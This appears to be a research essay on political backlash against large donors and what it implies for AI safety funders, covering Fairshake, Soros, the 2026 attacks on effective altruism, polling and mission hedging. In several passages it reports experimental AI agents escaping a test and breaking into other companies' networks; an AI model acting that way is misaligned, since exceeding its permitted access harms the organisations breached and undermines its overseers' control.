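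Everytown spent about $2.5 million on Virginia's legislative elections in 2019. Democrats won both chambers and expanded background checks within months. In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun law in almost 30 years.

Mass shootings and a financial scandal at the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group, also helped the cause of gun control, so Bloomberg cannot take all the credit. Still, his notoriety among gun owners did not prevent a decade of gains. The volunteers made the movement harder to dismiss as one man's project, because legislators met local mothers as well as paid lobbyists. AI safety donors also support rules that poll well, but they have no volunteer network of comparable size.

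### Fairshake and cryptocurrency

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Most of its money came from the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It spent about $40 million in Ohio to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of the industry, and $10 million to oppose Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. It also spent heavily to support Democrats, including Senate candidates in Arizona and Michigan.

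Brown and Porter both lost. Porter might well have lost anyway, and Brown's state of Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years. The spending's effect on other politicians probably mattered more. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency, which sets rules for digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value in dollars. The industry wanted the law, and 102 House Democrats voted for it.

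Many observers credit Fairshake with this change, and some of those votes plausibly came from members who feared losing their seats as Sherrod Brown did. But Trump had promised to help the industry and his family had gone into the business, so a Republican Congress might have passed a similar law without Fairshake.

Fairshake achieved this even though most Americans distrusted cryptocurrency. Few of them cared how Congress regulated it, and no rival network had the money to keep telling voters who was paying for the advertisements. Safety donors would find this method harder to copy because they want to restrain a rich industry that can pay to expose them, as Leading the Future did in New York. Fairshake has also become better known, and by 2026 some candidates were campaigning against its money.

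### Soros and the tax authorities

George Soros, a Hungarian-born investor, has given more than $30 billion to his Open Society Foundations, which fund human rights groups, independent media and liberal causes around the world. In 2017 Hungary's government put his face on billboards in a campaign against immigration. The next year it passed a "Stop Soros" law against groups that help migrants, and the foundations moved their Budapest office to Berlin. In the United States, a Trump supporter sent a pipe bomb to his home in 2018. Antisemitic conspiracy theories inspired many of the attacks on Soros, so his grants do not fully explain them.

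For years, George Soros's American critics mostly attacked him only in words. In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump ordered the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and other agencies to target the finances of what he called domestic terrorism. On 27 August 2026 the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of several left-leaning organisations, including Soros's Open Society, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group. The officials were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking exemptions and reportedly wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections.

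Two Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee demanded the blueprint a week later, according to the committee's *Wyden and Warnock Probe Political Targeting of Non-Profits By Trump Officials* (2026). In their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they pointed out that senior officials who ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer commit a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. They also asked what safeguards applied to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a former chief investment officer at Soros's fund. The senators were relying on the Post's report and had no separate proof that the plan existed.

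Frank Bisignano, the head of the IRS, testified that the agency never acted on the president's statements about his critics. He also told a House committee that he was committed "100 percent" to an IRS free of political targeting, according to Doggett and Sewell (2026). The two House Democrats complained that he had not answered the questions they sent him in April.

On 17 November The New York Times reported that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown on left-wing groups. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) noted that the pages of the internal memo the newspaper saw did not identify the subjects. The investigations' current status is unknown. The memo is therefore not evidence that Soros's foundations are under criminal investigation, but it does show that officials were interested in donors. *The IRS Has Launched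 at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) reports that officials looked at the payment records of people who had protested outside an immigration jail in New Jersey, and at organisations they suspected of funding the protests.

An organisation can lose money long before a court or the IRS decides anything. Major charitable giving platforms had suspended donations to the Southern Poverty Law Center by July, according to Rush, Marks and Schulkin (2026). In *If Federal Courts Don’t Trust Trump’s DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?*, they criticised the platforms for deferring to a Justice Department that courts no longer trusted. Having many small donors did not protect the center from the suspensions.

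### Government action and AI

No AI safety group is named in published accounts of the Treasury plan. The subjects of the criminal investigations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include one.

The closest official action concerns opponents of data centres. Jason Smith, the Republican who chaired the House tax committee, was investigating three left-wing non-profits, none of them an AI safety group: BreakThrough News, Tricontinental and The People's Forum. Bloomberg Government's *Tax-Exempt China Probe Hits Three Nonprofit Groups* (2026) reported that the committee believed Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive living in Shanghai, funded them. Dorgan (2026) reported in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era 'witch hunt'* that by August two of them had received subpoenas and accused the committee of McCarthyism.

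Smith has since connected this inquiry to AI. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* quoted his claim that China was paying non-profits to organise protests against data centres because it "wants to win computational dominance". He asked Bessent to take away the non-profits' tax exemptions. In September, he and fellow House Republican John Moolenaar accused the Chinese Communist Party of running an influence campaign through tax-exempt groups and social media (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

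The evidence for this is thin. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* found that the reports Republicans cited showed funding relationships and similar messages, but no direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. One of those reports also blamed billionaire donors with foreign ties. Safety donors could face the same accusation because one of them, Jaan Tallinn, is Estonian.

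Officials have also attacked effective altruism by name, at least once while taking official action. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. He accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September, and that its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The Commerce Department's export controls in June also affected Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that the label or the controls were punishment for its political gifts. OpenAI's subpoenas to safety groups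 came from a private lawsuit.

### Why some donors paid a higher price

| Donor | Already a partisan symbol? | Did the money enter a public institution? | Did opponents hold power? | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg and Chan | Not clearly | Yes, election offices | Yes, in many states | 29 states restrict such grants |
| Musk | Yes | No, but he campaigned over a court seat | Partly | Lost the race; soon gave again |
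| Bloomberg | To gun owners | No | Not fully in Colorado | Lost two senators; won laws later |
| Fairshake | No | No | No, after 2024 | A federal law its industry wanted |
| Soros | Yes | Mostly no | Yes, in Hungary and later Washington | An office driven abroad; reported threat to tax exemption |

Opponents who held government power did the most lasting harm. Colorado's gun owners removed two state senators but could not repeal the gun laws while Democrats still controlled part of the state government. Republican legislatures could ban election grants whether or not the grants had changed any votes. The Treasury can also make donors and charities spend heavily on lawyers, even if it never revokes a tax exemption.

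A donor's fame made these attacks easier, but avoiding party politics was not enough to prevent them. Zuckerberg was not an obvious partisan in 2020, but his election grants helped make Republicans see him as one. The grants probably provoked more legislation than Fairshake's advertisements did because people expect election offices, unlike campaigns, to stay neutral. Safety donors' grants to newsrooms and fellowships carry more risk of this kind of backlash than their super PACs do.

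Moskovitz already looks partisan to many Republicans. He and Tuna pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump, and *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) described him to Fox News readers as a Democratic megadonor. The Public First network is harder to label partisan because it also supports Republicans. Smith will lose the power to issue subpoenas when Democrats take over the House committees in January 2027, but the Trump administration will still run the Treasury and the IRS.

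All five cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor guide to how often large gifts cause trouble. In 2020 the Schwarzenegger Institute at the University of Southern California also gave election offices about $2.5 million in private grants, which few people remember. Musk spent over ten times as much on the 2024 elections as he did in Wisconsin, and Trump won.

Selection bias can also make political spending look more effective than it is. Fairshake became famous because its spending seemed to work, and journalists have little reason to write about an industry that spends millions on elections and gets nothing for it.

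## Do attacks on safety donors grow when AI risk is in the headlines?

One plausible hypothesis is that large gifts damage a cause's legitimacy more when AI danger is getting attention, because opponents attack safety donors more often and each attack does more damage. But attacks could become more frequent without doing more damage, for example if hardly anyone believes them.

When AI risk is in the headlines, journalists write more about everything connected with it, including the donors. Attacks on donors would then become more common even if nobody had grown more hostile, so the useful question is whether attacks grow faster than coverage of AI risk as a whole. Nobody has published a count that would answer it, but the dates and targets of the attacks in 2026 give a rough idea.

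### Quiet politics and sudden disasters

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), gives good reason to expect trouble when AI risk is in the headlines. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters ignored the subject, because legislators deferred to their expertise and governments often left the details to small committees where managers had strong influence. When voters paid attention, politicians could gain more by standing up to the managers, and lobbying became less effective.

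Much of safety donors' spending in Washington also funds quiet politics. A policy fellow has the most influence when a senator must write a technical rule that few voters have heard of. Once the rule becomes a public fight, reporters ask who pays the fellow, and the senator starts listening to voters as well as experts.

But the managers Culpepper studied lost influence because voters disagreed with them. Safety donors want rules that most voters support, so public attention could reduce the influence of the fellows they fund while helping those rules become law.

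Thomas Birkland, who studies how disasters change policy, used the term "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997) for sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at roughly the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, helped end a deadlock of more than a decade in Congress over who should pay for spills. These events change policy most when organised groups already have proposals and use the event to promote them. People who prefer the existing rules tend to play the event down or dispute its cause.

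On this theory, a serious AI accident should provoke a counterattack on safety donors. Groups that have prepared for years can respond within days, and opponents can then cite that speed as proof of a plot.

A visible danger can also protect the people who warned about it. Someone who hears that a billionaire pays for warnings about runaway AI may discount them if there is no other evidence. After an accident there is other evidence, so the source of the money matters less. The accident also draws attention away from attacks on the donors.

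### From the break-in to the "hoax" posts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic happened to announce its second gift to Public First Action on the day of the disclosure, which made it easy for opponents to link fear of AI to the money behind AI politics.

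The first official reactions were about the AI companies instead. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a hostile article in the conservative Stanford Review, gives the dates. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as his reason. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a revised version of the FRONTIER Act later that day. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development.

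House Democrats sent two letters on 10 August, one to OpenAI with 29 signatures and one to Anthropic with 22. They asked how OpenAI had monitored its agents and what Anthropic had changed since its own agents reportedly got into three companies' networks. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the lawmakers treated the episodes as close to a national security problem. They questioned the labs, not safety groups' donors.

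The mood changed in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying in a post that the labs were gambling with humanity's survival. More than 100 million people reportedly read it within a day. Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei also called for slower development.

People began to investigate Coxon almost at once. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry and that an effective altruist network had helped him get publicity. Goertzel accepted that the fear seemed heartfelt. If it was, the network's help was not astroturfing, though readers who took Coxon for a programmer with sudden doubts might feel misled. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) responded to the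 resignation by revisiting the history, money and government connections of the community around AI safety. He thought this history mattered more now that the community's alumni were asking for the public's trust.

These two essays are good evidence for the first half of the hypothesis because both discuss the people behind the warning in direct response to the attention it got.

More powerful critics soon joined in. David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). On 14 September President Trump posted that he was "breaking another Hoax" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He grouped fears of an AI takeover with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

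Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's earlier charge that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would benefit from it.

The Pentagon posted its slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" at about the same time. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that by 17 September the administration was running a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A memo about effective altruism and Amodei circulated in the White House the following week.

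### Creed, company or money?

A Trump political adviser who did not work for the White House wrote the memo. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the adviser claimed effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the builders of the movement's network, although both deny belonging to the movement. The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not tie any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

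Amodei's opponents prepared a second document for Trump to read before his dinner with Amodei, scheduled for 27 September. Its unknown writers complained about Amodei's "deep Democratic ties", his attacks on Trump and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* that they also imitated Trump's writing style.

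Axios' accounts of the two documents are mostly about beliefs, party loyalties and Anthropic, with little about super PACs or grants. The adviser could have written much the same memo even if safety donors had stayed out of elections. An attack on donors' beliefs is still backlash if it hurts their cause, because it targets the people behind the money.

Anthropic's political giving may have contributed indirectly. A company is easier to present as a political opponent when it finances a campaign for AI rules and its chief executive gives to election committees, even though Public First backs candidates of both parties.

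Other critics wrote about money, though not always political money. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, claimed that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round that Bankman-Fried led. Bankman-Fried did lead a $580 million round in 2022, but Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested before then, and his stake is weak evidence of who pays for safety advocacy now. Strom conceded that some of the public's fear was "certainly organic".

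The conservative columnist Conn Carroll called effective altruism an atheist religion of the global tech elite. In *Effective altruism*, Carroll (2026) described it as a wealthy global movement seeking influence over AI. Left-wing writers made similar complaints. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Futrelle (2026) wrote in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doom-mongering that Trump had complained about.

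Criticism from the left could matter more than the Pentagon's slogan because Democrats, who are about to take control of Congress, are more likely than Republicans to sponsor strict AI laws. Democratic legislators have little reason to care that Trump's advisers dislike effective altruism, but they might worry about appearing to side with billionaires.

Wang made the most direct attack on political spending in an article on 29 October, five days before the election. Wang alleged that effective altruists had used PACs, foundations and non-profits in a premeditated effort to exploit the break-in, the open letter and Coxon's resignation. Some of the connections are real. Two groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had helped organise the letter, and Encode takes money from Tallinn's fund. Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's leaders, had given to Jobs and Democracy PAC in April.

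Other connections are weak. Wang linked Page Hedley, another Guidelight leader, to Bankman-Fried because Hedley had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Hedley was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025, more than a year after FTX collapsed. Wang also called Anthropic the primary funder of Public First, but Anthropic's gifts made up less than half of what the group had raised by July and could not go to the PAC Adler supported.

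Lieu and Obernolte had both accepted donations from Anthropic, according to Wang, who cited rankings that put the company among their top contributors. Such rankings combine gifts from employees and any company PAC. The donations could have helped make the two men receptive. But two days after agents had broken into another company, a member of Congress had enough reason to write a bill without a donor's encouragement.

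The quick response to the break-in is therefore poor evidence of a plot. Birkland's theory predicts that any organised cause will use an accident that seems to prove it right, and safety donors had spent years paying people to be ready for such an accident.

### The election, the share sale and old quarrels

Trump called the warnings a hoax seven weeks before the midterm elections, so some attacks would probably have come even without the headlines. He blamed Democrats, and his surrogates saw Amodei as an easy opponent to campaign against. Still, effective altruism was an odd target for an election campaign.

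Few voters had heard of effective altruism, at least a few years earlier. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a survey of 6,130 people in which 19% claimed to know of it. After applying their strictest checks, the researchers estimated that only 2.6% really did. The figure must be higher now, but it suggests that the people behind the slogan were talking mainly to the president, the technology industry and their own supporters online.

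Anthropic's share sale also made it a more attractive target. Investors expected the offering to be a record, which gave critics and the press a reason to examine the company before November. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) cited the coming sale as the reason for returning to the subject and warned that it would bring billions of dollars to effective altruism. Torres, a former member of the movement, has criticised it for years and is not an ally of Trump. The sale would have brought more scrutiny of safety donors' wealth even if no agent had escaped from a test.

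The administration's quarrels with Anthropic over exports and military use of its models began even earlier. Months before the memo, White House officials advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because, as one official told Curi and Caputo, Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, and Altman joined the calls for slower development. If headlines about danger were enough to attract attacks, OpenAI should have suffered at least as many as Anthropic. Yet the memo focused on Amodei, whom people around Trump regarded as the main spokesman for AI safety. OpenAI was on better terms with the industry's side because its president was among Leading the Future's largest donors. The older quarrels therefore explain the choice of targets better than the headlines do, though the headlines may explain why the attacks came in September.

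### Attacks in quieter times

Critics were attacking safety donors before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), a New York Post investigation that a blog reposted on 14 May, appeared ten weeks earlier. The newspaper called effective altruism "billionaire-backed" and claimed the movement had embedded more than 80 journalists in major newsrooms. That was several times the number of Tarbell's fellows in 2025, so the Post was probably counting people with much looser ties. It cited the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein as someone with longstanding links to the movement.

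| Attacks | What had recently happened |
|---|---|
| October to December 2023: reports on fellowships and RAND | Congress and the White House were working on AI rules |
| Mid-2024: attacks on the sponsors of SB 1047 | The bill was moving through California's legislature |
| October and November 2025: Sacks's accusations and the row over OpenAI's subpoenas | California had passed SB 53, and both sides were organising super PACs |
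| May and June 2026: the Post's investigation and attacks on Alex Bores's backers | Public First was spending heavily in primaries |
| September 2026: Trump, the Pentagon and the White House memo | Lab leaders had just called for a slowdown; the break-in was seven weeks old |

The wave of attacks in 2023 fits the hypothesis fairly well. That May, leading AI scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and AI risk was in the news for months. But the critics who wrote about Horizon's fellows were reacting to influence over legislation, and no AI accident had occurred.

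In 2024 and 2025, the attacks usually came shortly after a bill or the launch of a new political organisation. Sacks, for example, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a few weeks after a law it supported was enacted.

In 2026, too, opponents seem to have reacted more to the prospect of restrictions on AI than to the news that AI had done something dangerous. Trump's posts came 55 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but only six days after Coxon resigned and even sooner after the heads of several labs asked for a slowdown. August is a slow month in Washington, which may explain some of the delay.

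Attention may still have played a part, because an accident makes new laws more likely and so gives opponents more to fear. The break-in gave Lieu a reason for his bill and helped persuade lab leaders to speak out. If the demands that followed the break-in prompted the attacks, then the break-in led to them indirectly.

### What the public thought

The attacks did not noticeably reassure people. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Fortune, Forlini cited the result as a sign that anti-AI feeling had grown since the administration began its campaign, but one poll can't show a change without an earlier one to compare it with. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the poll on 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, so pollsters also probably did much of their interviewing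 before people could react.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a slightly later online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 76% put safety ahead of innovation, including 73% of Republicans. Trump's handling of AI policy had 19% approval and 52% disapproval. Among Republicans, 40% approved of it, well below the 77% who approved of his performance as president. The results omit the name of whoever ran the poll, so they deserve some caution, but they do not suggest that Republican voters had accepted the president's view that the danger was a hoax.

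Better-known pollsters got similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. By early October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

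Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most informative of these surveys because it repeated a question from the spring. On 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite months of news about rogue agents and two weeks of official mockery. The question concerned daily life, so people could have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer.

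Quinnipiac also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When respondents had to choose, however, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Safety donors who emphasise runaway AI are therefore focusing on the less common of these two worries.

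In addition, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The focus on Amodei in September therefore has both drawbacks and benefits for other safety donors. Voters who distrust AI executives may discount a warning because it comes from one, but they also have no reason to believe rival executives who call the warning exaggerated.

In a survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The partisan gap predates Trump's posts, though they may have widened it. Demand Progress had found a 20-point difference between the parties in distrust of AI companies ten months earlier.

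None of these results directly measures a loss of legitimacy. The pollsters asked about AI, its makers and the president, not about safety groups or their funders. A voter could want strict rules and still distrust the Center for AI Safety. The polls do show that any such distrust had not turned most people against the rules.

Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch effective altruism, offered a more direct measure in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. Those people are a small and unusual part of the public, and many of them probably learned about the movement because they were already sympathetic to its ideas. The movement's leaders also told AFP that it was growing. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*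 (2026) quotes Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York and said the scrutiny had made people curious. A movement can gain members while outsiders trust it less, so growth is weak evidence that the attacks did no harm.

### Votes and bills

AI was not voters' top concern that autumn, even though it was in the headlines. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters in mid-October to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%. AI had no category of its own, and answers that fitted no category totalled 2%. Some voters who named the economy may have been thinking of AI, but few voters can have chosen a candidate mainly because of a dispute about effective altruism.

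The timing of the September attacks also limited their effect on votes and left them little chance of costing a candidate a seat. Experiments suggest that attacks on a candidate's backers do the most damage in primaries, which were nearly over by the middle of September. The Democratic victory in November gives no sign that calling the danger a hoax won votes for Republicans.

It is unclear how much the attacks slowed the bills from Lieu and Obernolte, who introduced them before the worst of the attacks. Trump's opposition was a much bigger obstacle than any donor's reputation, since he could veto a bill and few Republicans wanted to defy him.

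The attacks could have done more harm by turning AI safety into a partisan issue. Members of both parties had proposed bills within two days of the break-in, and Forlini reported fears that the campaign against effective altruism would destroy this common ground. If Republican legislators associate safety rules with a movement their president mocks, they may refuse to support rules that most of their own voters want, and national polls would not show that damage.

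For the same reason, a memo for the White House can do harm without changing public opinion. Its author needed to persuade only Trump and a few officials, who had more power over Anthropic than any group of voters. The evidence that it persuaded even them is mixed. Trump had agreed to dine with Amodei the same week, and a source told Curi that the White House was trying to get everyone to the table.

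### Which parts of the hypothesis hold up

Attention to AI danger probably brings more attacks on people who fund AI safety. Goertzel, Duncan and Wang all wrote in direct response to the events of July and September, and no earlier wave had involved the president and the Pentagon at once. The midterms and the share sale make it impossible to say how much of the increase was due to fear of AI. It is also unknown whether attacks grew faster than coverage of the subject.

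The evidence better fits the narrower claim that opponents attack when safety advocates seem close to getting something, such as a law in California, a seat in Manhattan or an agreement among the labs to slow down. They have done so with and without an accident in the news. A donor who waited for AI to leave the headlines would avoid some scrutiny but would still face attacks once a serious bill had a chance of passing.

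The claim that each attack does more damage has much less support. Voters still favoured safety rules by very wide margins after the president had called the danger a hoax, and the break-in gave them a reason to support those rules whether or not they trusted any donor. Culpepper's theory helps explain this, because the publicity drew in a public that already agreed with the donors' policies. The publicity could have hurt the donors if their policies had been unpopular.

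Republican officials are the main exception. They have reason to care what Trump thinks of effective altruism, regardless of what their voters believe about AI, and they can block a bill that most of the public supports.

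## How should a donor weigh these costs if AI progress is fast?

Fast AI progress would probably make safety donors' money more useful, because there would be less time to make the technology safe. It would probably also bring more attacks on them, since opponents tend to attack when restrictions on AI look likely. Many donors would also be richer than ever, because they own shares in AI companies. Whether they should spend heavily then depends largely on how much hostility they would face even if they spent nothing.

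### Mission hedging

A donor can buy assets that gain value as a problem gets worse, so that they have the most money when it is most needed. Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, called this mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) and gave the example of a foundation that fights lung cancer and holds more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. The foundation has more to spend on anti-smoking campaigns if smoking increases, and if smoking declines it loses money that it no longer needs.

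Investing in AI shares can do more good even when it lowers a donor's average wealth. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and that $1 million does one unit of good if progress is slow and three if it is fast. A diversified fund worth $100 million in either case does 200 units of good on average. A fund of AI shares worth $40 million if progress is slow and $150 million if it is fast is worth less on average, $95 million, but does an average of 245 units of good. If money were equally useful in both cases, the diversified fund would do more good on average.

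Roth Tran's model splits the effect of moving a small amount of money from share *k* to share *j* into three parts:

change in expected utility = E[U] × E[r_j − r_k] + (β_j − β_k) × Cov(U, r_m − r_f) + Cov(U, ε_j − ε_k)

Here U is the good an extra dollar would do, and r is a share's return. The first part is the difference in expected returns. The second depends on β, which measures how strongly a share follows the market, and on whether money is more useful when the market (r_m) beats a safe investment (r_f). The last part concerns ε, the movements in a share's return that are specific to the company. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of these, but a mission hedger wants them if they are large and positive when money is most useful.

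The full model also counts three things against owning a company the foundation opposes: lost donations, any help the investment gives the company, and the foundation's own distaste for it. Roth Tran thought lost donations would rarely matter, because 64% of American private foundations received none in 2011. The Gates Foundation kept its controversial investments after the Los Angeles Times ran a series of articles criticizing them. But donors who work in politics also need legislators and allied groups to trust them, so a bad reputation can hurt them even if they never ask anyone for money.

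Roth Tran was not very worried that a foundation's investment would help the company, because buying shares from another investor gives the company no cash and one foundation is unlikely to move the share price much. This reasoning does not excuse Moskovitz and Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic when it was raising money to start its work.

### How well AI shares fit the idea

AI shares look like a hedge for safety donors. If AI improves faster than investors expect, the leading companies' earnings and share prices should rise just as safety work becomes more urgent.

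Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, tested whether donors should invest in AI shares so that they have more to give if AI progress is fast, and was doubtful. Dickens estimated that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, where 1 means moving together perfectly and 0 means unrelated. An index of chip makers had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Under most of Dickens's assumptions, donors would do more good with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

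One reason for the weak correlation was that the companies doing the most AI research in 2022, such as Google, earned most of their money from other businesses. Donors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose business depends almost entirely on AI. Those shares should be a better hedge, but they have traded for too short a time to test this.

Dickens also doubted whether money is more useful when progress is fast. If too little time is left to finish the necessary research, an extra dollar may achieve less than it would in a slower world. In one version of the model, where donors' wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, Dickens could find no plausible numbers that favoured hedging.

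The answer also depends on what the money buys. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* suggests that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Building up AI safety research in China, which takes a long time, looks more valuable if AI arrives later.

A hedge can also fail in the worst cases. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a post on an effective altruist forum, warns that AI shares may crash if AI goes badly, which is when donations are most needed. For example, a government could shut a company down after an accident. In the invented example above, a fund worth $150 million when progress is slow and $40 million when it is fast would do 135 units of good on average, far less than the diversified fund.

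The post acknowledges the counterargument that if AI shares fall, the most likely reason is that AI has turned out less powerful than expected. Donors would then lose money when they needed it less, which is how a hedge is supposed to work. AI shares therefore protect a donor against AI that is powerful and profitable, but not against a disaster that ruins the companies responsible.

### How far safety funding depends on AI shares

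Most safety donors own AI shares because they invested early or work for an AI company, but the shares affect their giving much as a deliberate hedge would.

*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that Silicon Valley's new wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public and that donors would spend 10% of their new charitable assets each year. If 5% of that $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expected to commit to it in 2026.

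Berger would not predict how much of the money Coefficient would handle, because its potential donors at Anthropic will each make their own choices. Many of them may prefer global health or animal welfare to AI safety. Berger also denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation".

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November. The table shows what its main charitable commitments would be worth at that price, based on figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

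| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | When the money could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Mostly after spring 2027 |
| Company gifts matching those pledges | About $46 billion | No fixed date for grants to charities |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $112 billion | Founders face sale restrictions for up to a year, and the pledge is not binding |

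Without the founders' pledge, the total was about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95 on their first day. Four days later the price was $87.64 and the total had fallen by $12 billion, more than ten times what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined. By 4 December, according to Fortune, the shares had risen to about 45% above the offer price.

The Public Benefit Fund could grow faster than the share price, because Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a starting point, reportedly the offer price. If AI progress drives up the price, this arrangement works much like a deliberate hedge.

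Little of this money could have affected the 2026 elections. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported. After that, they could spend much more of their own money on politics before the 2028 elections.

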